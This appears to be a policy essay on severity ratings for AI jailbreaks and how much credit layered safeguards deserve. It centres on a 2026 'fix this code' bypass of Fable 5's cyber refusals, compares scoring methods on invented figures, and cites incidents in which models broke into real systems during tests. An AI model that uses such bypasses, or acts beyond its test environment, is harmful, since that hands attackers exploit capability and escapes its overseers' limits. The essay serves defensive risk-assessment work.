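An assessor can use statements like these to estimate how much protection the remaining safeguards give. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who gets four attempts per account would have about a 4% chance with each account, and would need 17 or 18 accounts for an even chance of getting one type 1 exploit. If the identity check makes accounts hard to get, refusal training and bans together protect well against types 1 and 2, but they give no protection against type 3, because the attacker had the browser exploit 22 hours before the suspension.

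## Should a rating change when the other safeguards change, and who decides?

Test results for the remaining safeguards show only how they worked on the day of the test. Developers retrain classifiers, change the rules for particular customers and connect models to new tools, so a correct rating may be wrong two months later. The person who decides whether to revise it usually works for the company that made the model. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 raised both problems. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one bypass was and had no agreed method for settling the disagreement.

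### "Fix this code"

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger cyber safeguards and was open to everyone, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past those safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. A patch shows where the flaw was, so an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses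 in someone else's software. Anthropic later disclosed that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes.

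Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the model couldn't stay available, and Lutnick replied that this was the point, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

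### Why officials called it serious

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, so what is known of the government's reasons comes mostly from what officials said afterwards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

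Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* went further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities, which would be an enormous capability gain. Nothing in Moussouris's description of the Amazon paper supports that report, and Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any capability unique to Mythos.

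Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that the company initially held that this was "not a real issue". A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. People close to Anthropic dispute this, saying that the company never refused to fix anything and that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

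Some of the distrust predated the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to suspicions that a Chinese group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. It is therefore hard to tell how much the order reflected a judgment about the severity of one finding.

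In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles such assessments. He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to. S&P Global's (2026) report on the hearing includes no findings from the evaluation.

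### Why Anthropic called it minor

Anthropic based its case on uplift. In its tests, weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had matched Amazon's results. It also said the request fell within Fable 5's safety margin. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter with a similar argument. Moussouris wouldn't call the request a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

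Those tests didn't show what else the technique could get out of Fable 5. Mowshowitz, who thinks nothing went wrong, proposes a further test on real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would attack the software using Fable 5 and the "fix this code" request, and the results would be compared with attempts using the other two models.

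Anthropic also stressed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. A commenter on the LessWrong post *American government takes down Claude Fable* objected that an attacker may not need one, and could switch to a different narrow jailbreak whenever the last one stops working. This is a fair objection for cyberattacks, though each new jailbreak would take time and risk exposing the attacker's account.

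### Did the remaining safeguards affect either judgment?

Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that it tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or expensive, and monitors traffic so it can shut down attacks that succeed. For the monitoring, it required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days. Anthropic argued that together these measures make Fable 5 about as risky as models already on the market.

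That is a claim about the whole product. But Anthropic explained why this particular finding was minor by pointing to what other models could do. It didn't say whether monitoring had flagged the researchers, or how quickly it would have stopped a real attacker using the same request. Its published argument for a low rating would be almost as strong if Fable 5 had no monitoring.

The government has said even less publicly about the other layers. Sacks spoke of the guardrails as a single barrier that Amazon had broken. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan say that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Monitoring would earn no credit under that standard, because it acts after a bypass. The public record doesn't show whether officials considered Anthropic's monitoring and found it inadequate, or never considered it.

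The reversal is just as hard to interpret. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place. Mythos 5 has fewer cyber safeguards than Fable 5, so he presumably meant limits on who could use it. On June 30 he lifted the remaining export restrictions, citing the risks "now presented" by the two models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which change had persuaded officials.

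One possible explanation is a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they already considered the old safeguards that strong, the classifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

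The classifier also did little to stop people from finding the flaws described in Amazon's report, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws. The change matters for harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find, which Amazon's demonstration didn't cover. But it interrupted more ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### A fixed rating or a current one

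Suppose someone had rated Amazon's technique on June 12. A fixed rating would have been the same on July 1, even though the technique almost never worked by then, so it would not have helped a customer decide whether Fable 5 was safe to use in July. A rating updated when the safeguards change would have fallen, and Anthropic would have received credit for the repair.

A fixed rating is easier to compare across findings and harder to influence. If the rating depends on how well monitoring works, the developer can lower it by making claims that outsiders can't check, and an official can raise it by refusing to believe those claims. Both sides had strong reasons to want a particular rating in June, when Anthropic had two flagship models offline and had filed to sell shares to the public, and officials had publicly committed to the view that the finding was serious.

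A developer could give each bypass two ratings, a permanent one for the bypass itself and a dated one that accounts for the current safeguards, much as CVSS has Base and Environmental scores. Only the dated rating would need updating, and Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has no rule for when to reassess it.

### How a low rating goes stale

Retuning a classifier is the most routine cause. Anthropic said in June that it would keep refining the new cyber classifier to reduce false alarms, so the 99% figure applies to one version of it. In August, it adjusted a different classifier to flag far fewer harmless biology requests, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. This change was sensible for biologists, but a wide safety margin also stops some jailbreaks that only slightly disguise a harmful request. A developer should therefore retest any bypass that it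 rated low because the old margin caught it.

Exempting some customers from a safeguard can let much more misuse through. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of the misuse in a gap, and the developer exempts customers who account for 20% of that misuse. The share that gets through rises from 10% to 28% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%). If attackers can arrange to become exempt customers, that share could approach 100%. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it changed some safety interventions and introduced new privacy protections for business users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anyone whose June rating counted the 30-day data retention as a safeguard would need to check whether it still applied to those customers.

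A model can also gain access to tools that the assessor assumed it didn't have. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and a contractor's misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. A tester could reasonably have accepted the missing safeguards because they assumed the models couldn't reach real systems, but the misconfiguration made that assumption false without any change to the models.

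The clearest documented case of a stale rating concerns a whole category of risk rather than a single jailbreak. Anthropic changed its earlier rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons after discovering an 11-month gap in a classifier's coverage, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's review of Anthropic's report. The gap was apparently the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor chats. The blogger lists this as one of two ratings that became more severe, though neither rose above "low".

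Anthropic's mistake was assuming that the classifier was running, not misjudging how well it worked. A rating that changes with the other safeguards is only as accurate as the developer's knowledge of them, and here the correction came almost a year late. Recording the assumption with the rating, as in "Low, provided the classifier screens all traffic", would help because engineers could test it automatically every day. If the test fails, the rating can revert to what it would be without the classifier until someone reviews it.

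### Developers grading their own products

In their August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that developers shouldn't be the only judges of these ratings. Developers grade reports about their own models, often with rubrics they don't publish. A finding that one company considers top severity might barely interest another. Developers also have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They may even avoid documenting a problem, for fear that the record could help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit.

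Barton-Cooper experienced this in October 2025, when he sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Both writers find jailbreaks and report them to developers, so they also have an interest in the outcome, but the incentives they describe would exist no matter who pointed them out.

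They propose that each developer publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include any such decision in published statistics, so that others could see if it habitually graded low.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them on a common scale and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would keep the details confidential while developers worked on a fix, then publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. The clearinghouse would follow the example of CERT/CC, which has coordinated the handling of software flaws between researchers and vendors since 1988.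 In July, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

### What publication would tell an attacker

Developers can reply that describing their defenses in full would help attackers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper partly agree. They think publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix is dangerous, and they would let nondisclosure agreements cover harmful outputs and complete prompts.

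The reply is a weak argument against publishing a rubric, since Anthropic has already published its draft scale and a long list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers are and aren't meant to block. It is a much stronger argument against publishing the reasons for a particular low rating. An attacker who read "Low, because account review usually catches this within a day" would learn that the bypass works and that there is a day to use it. Ratings that take other safeguards into account are therefore harder to explain in public than ratings of the flaw alone, and they also most need an outside check. The developer could show the evidence to an independent grader in confidence and publish only the rating and the grader's name.

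### When the vendor and an outsider disagree

Software vendors also score flaws in their own products, but outsiders can publish competing scores. For years, the US National Vulnerability Database listed its own CVSS score beside the vendor's, along with the metric ratings behind each score, so readers could see where the two differed.

The outside score isn't always better. In 2023, the database gave a near-maximum 9.8 to an old bug in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected that the bug could only make curl wait too briefly before retrying a download. The database later lowered the score to 3.3. Stenberg could win the argument in public because anyone can read curl's code and reproduce the bug.

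Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with Fable 5's monitoring. An outsider can dispute a rating of the flaw or the uplift by reproducing a jailbreak and comparing the output with that of other models. But to dispute the credit given for the remaining safeguards, they need the developer's logs and permission to test each safeguard separately. Anthropic has promised the US government roughly this kind of access, including the ability to test new safeguards independently after a significant jailbreak.

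But the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute, so its testers might not persuade the company's supporters. Anthropic enlisted Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has decades of relevant experience, but the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Each side would find it harder to dismiss a reviewer whom both had accepted before anyone reported a jailbreak.

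## When partial coverage justifies a low rating: one gap scored four ways

The four methods are easiest to compare on the same set of facts. The researcher's new wording gets four of ten types of exploit request past the classifier, and refusal training still covers part of that gap. The table lists the other details, which are all assumed.

| Fact | Assumed value |
| --- | --- |
| Most dangerous request | Type 3, an exploit for a widely used browser |
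| Uplift | No freely available model writes these exploits reliably, and each would save an expert several days |
| Refusal training's miss rate on ordinary exploit requests | 10% |
| Its miss rate on requests that use the new wording | 55% |
| Account review | Suspends the account a day after the first working exploit |
| Who knows the wording | The researcher and the developer |

The 55% is an average over the four types. Refusal training always fails on types 3 and 4, and fails at its ordinary rate of one in ten on types 1 and 2.

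### The four scores

Someone rating the flaw by itself can use the CVSS 3.1 formula. If the only impact is a high loss of integrity, Impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. Anyone on the internet can use the wording, and types 3 and 4 take no extra effort, so Exploitability is 3.89. The sum rounds up to 7.5, a High rating. An assessor who counts an ordinary user account as a required privilege would get 6.5, a Medium rating.

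For uplift, the assessor adds up points on the four axes of the CJS scale. The points and band limits here are invented for the example. Each axis runs from 0 to 4, and totals of 1–4 are Low, 5–8 Medium, 9–12 High and 13–16 Critical. Capability gain gets 3. Breadth gets 2 because two types reliably get through. Ease of weaponization gets 3 because the wording works on the first try but the attacker still has to fit the exploit to a target. Discoverability gets 0, the score Anthropic gives a technique that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential. The total is 8, which is Medium.

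The end-to-end result depends on which types are on the list. The comparisons below use types 3 and 4 because the researcher already has a working browser exploit. The system therefore counts as beaten in these comparisons.

The fourth method needs an estimate of added harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far untested method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, calculates expected loss from misuse by multiplying the chance of an attempt, the chance that it succeeds against the controls, and the average harm when it does. Suppose attackers send 400 requests a year for the four types, and 5% of these use the new wording because a few attackers find it independently. Those 20 requests get past the classifier. Refusal training misses 55% of them, so the model delivers 11 exploits. If one in ten leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, at an average cost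 of $2 million, the added loss is $2.2 million a year.

Account review doesn't justify a reduction, because each answer is a complete exploit. The finding is Medium if the severity bands rise by a factor of ten, as on the NRC's scale for nuclear plants, and Low ends at $1 million.

### Where the differences come from

CVSS gives the highest rating because it has no metric for what the exploit can do or how many attackers know the wording. The engineer and the manager could agree on every fact in the table and still differ about whether a severity rating should include those two factors.

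The manager's original rating of Low could have come from a factual mistake. Using refusal training's ordinary miss rate of 10% instead of 55% gives two delivered exploits and a loss of $400,000, which is Low. A test on requests that use the wording would correct the mistake, and the engineer and the manager wouldn't have to agree on a method first.

Without that test, the assessor can only put limits on the loss. When nobody has shown that two controls fail independently, Srivastava uses Fréchet bounds. If the controls fail with probabilities a and b, the chance that both fail is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. Here the classifier misses 5% of the 400 requests and refusal training misses roughly 10%, so between 0% and 5% get past both. That means 0 to 20 exploits and $0 to $4 million in added loss, so the finding could be Low or Medium.

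The CJS and total-risk ratings are both Medium, but this is partly a coincidence. They respond differently when the facts change.

### Changing one fact at a time

| What changes | Flaw alone | Uplift (invented points) | End-to-end test | Added loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.5, High | 8, Medium | Beaten | $2.2 million, Medium |
| Refusal training stops 99% of requests that use the wording | 5.9, Medium | 5, Medium | Probably holds | $40,000, Low |
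| The exploits are ones anyone can download | 7.5, High | CJS-0 | Not on the list | About zero, Low |
| One exploit can cause $1 billion in damage | 7.5, High | 9, High, or higher at the assessor's discretion | Beaten | $1.1 billion, Critical |
| Both safeguards use the same underlying model | 7.5, High | 8, Medium | Beaten | $2.2 million, Medium |
| The wording becomes public | 7.5, High | 12, High | Beaten | $44 million, High |

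When refusal training stops 99% of the requests, the CVSS score falls because an attacker now has to get around a built-in protection. An assessor who treats the classifier as a separate product would leave the score at 7.5. The CJS total falls by only three points, all from the ease of weaponization rating. Capability gain stays at 3 because Anthropic defines it by what "a single successful jailbreak" gives the attacker, however rare success is.

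The fall to $40,000 assumes each attacker tries once. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of success. If all 20 requests came from attackers that persistent, the loss would be about $2.5 million and the rating would return to Medium. If each were banned after four attempts, the loss would be about $160,000. A Low rating here depends on account enforcement as well as refusals, so the developer has to test both.

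A developer using CVSS would treat the downloadable exploits as urgently as the browser exploit. The other methods give a low rating or no rating, if someone has checked whether the same wording also works on harder tasks.

A low rating requires more coverage when the potential harm is catastrophic. If refusal training stopped 99% of requests in the billion-dollar case, the expected loss would still be $20 million a year, which is High. To bring the loss below $1 million, refusal training would have to miss fewer than one request in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to make about 6,000 attempts without a success.

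An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Srivastava requires at least one stress scenario for every high-consequence harm, meaning a severe but plausible case worked through without assigning it a probability. A low expected loss can't replace that scenario. Strong controls lower the residual risk, but the harm stays in the high-consequence category, which has stricter rules on evidence.

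The safeguards' shared underlying model changes none of the scores, because the 55% was measured by testing this wording and already includes the effect of whatever the safeguards have in common. When nobody has run that test, the shared model makes the 10% figure much harder to defend. It also makes a slightly different wording more likely to beat both safeguards.

### Five conditions for lowering a rating

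Chemical engineers' rules for protection layers can be adapted to a reported bypass. Another safeguard should lower the rating only if:

- testers have tried it on this bypass and on variants of it
- it acts before the attacker has what the attack needs
- it covers every route on which the bypass works
- it has no known weakness in common with the broken safeguard that a variant could use
- someone monitors it, and its loss triggers a new rating.

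General tests of a safeguard can't replace a test against the bypass. One of the seven safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, a middle-layer probe, scored 0.93 at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On Vicuna, it blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the 100 that an automated attack optimized, because the attack moved their scores into the range the probe treats as harmless. On Llama 2, the same kind of probe blocked 49% of the optimized prompts, so even results against the right attack may not hold for another model.

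Grading can also distort a test's results. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader found that 167 of those were successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by seven to nine points per safeguard. A developer that reports "no successes in 300 attempts" should say how many of the 300 its grader refused to score.

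Account review in the researcher's case fails the timing condition because it acts a day too late. Human approval can fail in a similar way if the reviewer sees the action but cannot block or reverse it. Srivastava would treat as refuted any claim that such a reviewer controls the risk. He or she would credit other reviewers only after measuring how many planted errors they catch under a realistic workload.

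A safeguard can meet both of those conditions on one product and be much weaker on another. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer cyber jailbreak requests than GPT-6 Astra. If the same classifier screened both models, bypassing it would open a gap in both, and an attacker would choose Sol, so the rating would have to be based on the weaker model. Protection can also vary between routes within one product. In Owiredu-Ashley's test, the agent reached an attacker's address with a tool that the filter had left in place.

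The condition about shared weaknesses is the hardest to apply. Suppose refusal training and the classifier come from the same base model, which handles one rare text encoding badly. The reported wording doesn't use that encoding, so refusal training passes its test, but the next attacker combines the wording with the encoding and beats both safeguards. Yet a rule against any shared component would rule out almost all credit, because nearly all safeguards around a model have something in common, if only the model they protect. It seems more reasonable to ask whether this kind of bypass could exploit the shared part, and to test variants that try to.

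Monitoring matters because a correct rating can become wrong without any large change. Under Srivastava's proposal, each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, and the claim it supported returns to "unresolved". Small patches trigger only a review, or nothing, and the rules don't account for their combined effect. If refusal training starts with a 1% miss rate on the bypass, and each of 20 small updates raises that rate by 15%, the increases compound to a miss rate of about 16%. A scheduled retest would catch this even if no single update triggered one.

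A finding can meet all five conditions and still not be Low. The billion-dollar exploit would stay High even if a well-tested safeguard stopped 99% of requests. The conditions establish that the coverage is real, but the assessor still has to consider how much gets through and how much harm it could do.

### Little harm and good coverage are different reasons

A finding can be rated Low because the answers are nearly harmless or because another safeguard stops the dangerous ones. The downloadable exploits are nearly harmless, so they would stay Low even if the developer switched off refusal training. The browser exploit is Low because a safeguard that is 99% effective covers it, and it would become Medium or worse without refusal training.

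The developer can therefore close a report about downloadable exploits once it has checked that the wording doesn't unlock anything better. If a report is rated Low because of another safeguard's coverage, the developer should keep it open, record which safeguard the rating depends on, and still fix the gap.

A single score can hide how much a low rating depends on the controls. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) calculates risk by multiplying factors such as threat frequency and severity, then dividing by the effectiveness of the controls. Anything that makes attacks harder or recovery faster goes in the divisor, which sensibly avoids counting it twice. But a risk of 100 divided by 10 and a risk of 10 divided by 1 both equal 10, and only the first would rise sharply if the controls failed.

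*CORTEX* (2025) mixes the two reasons more thoroughly by making residual risk one modifier in a composite score. The modifier is high, 0.75 to 0.85, for systems without features such as version logging, human oversight or fallback mechanisms. An assessor could therefore lower the score by pointing to a logging system that does nothing about the bypass.

### Publishing two numbers

The obvious remedy is to publish one rating for the gap alone and another for the system as deployed. Both should use the same scale, so that the difference between them is the credit given to the other safeguards. On the invented CJS points, switching off refusal training would let all four types through and raise breadth from 2 to 3. The gap alone would score 9 (High) and the deployed system 8 (Medium), so readers could see that refusal training was contributing very little.

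Some methods for assessing AI risk already separate inherent risk from residual risk. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) calculates inherent risk first and residual risk after mitigation, and cites the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 as recommending that separation.

The closest working example comes from FedRAMP, the US program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies. Cloud providers keep a list of known weaknesses, and FedRAMP's *Plan of Actions and Milestones (POA&M) Template Completion Guide* (2021) gives each weakness an "Original Risk Rating" and an "Adjusted Risk Rating" in separate columns. To lower a rating, a provider must submit a request describing its mitigating factors, and the government's authorizing official must approve it. Only an approved adjustment can change the repair date. If a scanner raises its own rating, the provider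 can record the increase without a request.

FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)* gives providers 30 days to fix Critical and High risks, 90 days for Moderate ones and 180 for Low. If only a supplier can fix a High-risk flaw, the provider must use other controls to bring the risk down to Moderate within 30 days. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for a bypass whose fix has to wait for the next training run.

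FedRAMP has treated these rules as legacy material since June 2026, while it moves to a new set. The rules show that two ratings are practical for routine use, but they set a lower standard of evidence than the five conditions. Providers must describe their compensating controls, and an outside assessor or official checks the claim, but nobody has to test those controls by attacking them with the flaw. The 2021 guide had a column for automatic downgrades by providers with prior approval. A developer with hundreds of bypass reports would be tempted to automate downgrades too, and credit for other safeguards could become routine.

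Using two numbers also has drawbacks. Each side in a dispute can quote the one it prefers, as Anthropic and the US government probably would have done in June. The second number also takes work to produce and keep current, and Resilient Cyber points out that most organizations never adjusted their CVSS base scores for their own circumstances. To deal with this, the system rating could default to the gap rating until someone supplies evidence for a lower one.

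Attackers could also infer from a pair of High ratings for an unrepaired gap that nothing else is in the way, so the developer could give both ratings to an independent grader immediately and publish them after the repair. That grader could also approve reductions in the ratings, much as FedRAMP's authorizing official does. This would address Gleave and Barton-Cooper's concern about developers grading themselves.

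### The case against refusing all credit

These conditions could make credit for partial coverage so hard to earn that almost every finding stays High. Security teams have long dealt with that problem. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing them at random. It also reports that EPSS version 3, which predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, can give the same risk coverage as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the work.

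In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. Priority depends on whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and what they gain from it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the order to the number of flaws AI is now finding. The order supports rating by risk, but it doesn't endorse giving credit for other safeguards, which count among the four factors only if they reduce exposure.

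Suppose an AI developer has 40 open bypasses and can repair ten a month, but only four of the 40 get anything dangerous out of the deployed system. If all 40 are rated High, the team has no reason to start with those four, and a random choice would repair one of them in the first month, on average. Testing every bypass against the full system, at 300 attempts each, would take 12,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated tools. The team could then repair all four first.

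Refusing credit can also penalize developers for adding safeguards. A developer with one classifier has one layer for researchers to bypass. If it adds refusal training and a monitor, researchers can report three bypasses, each rated High, although an attacker now has to bypass all three layers. The developer could improve its record by removing two of them. A lower system rating would remove that incentive, as long as the new layers have to pass a test. Otherwise the developer could earn the same credit by adding several filters that all miss the same requests.

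Giving other safeguards too much or too little credit is costly, but the cost of giving too much grows with the potential harm. Under FedRAMP's deadlines, rating the browser exploit Low instead of Medium would leave the gap open for up to 90 more days, adding about $540,000 in expected losses. Rating the billion-dollar exploit Low instead of Critical would leave it open for up to 150 more days, adding about $450 million. A developer could reasonably lower the browser exploit's rating based on a few dozen tests, even with some uncertainty, but should keep the billion-dollar exploit at Critical while testing continues.
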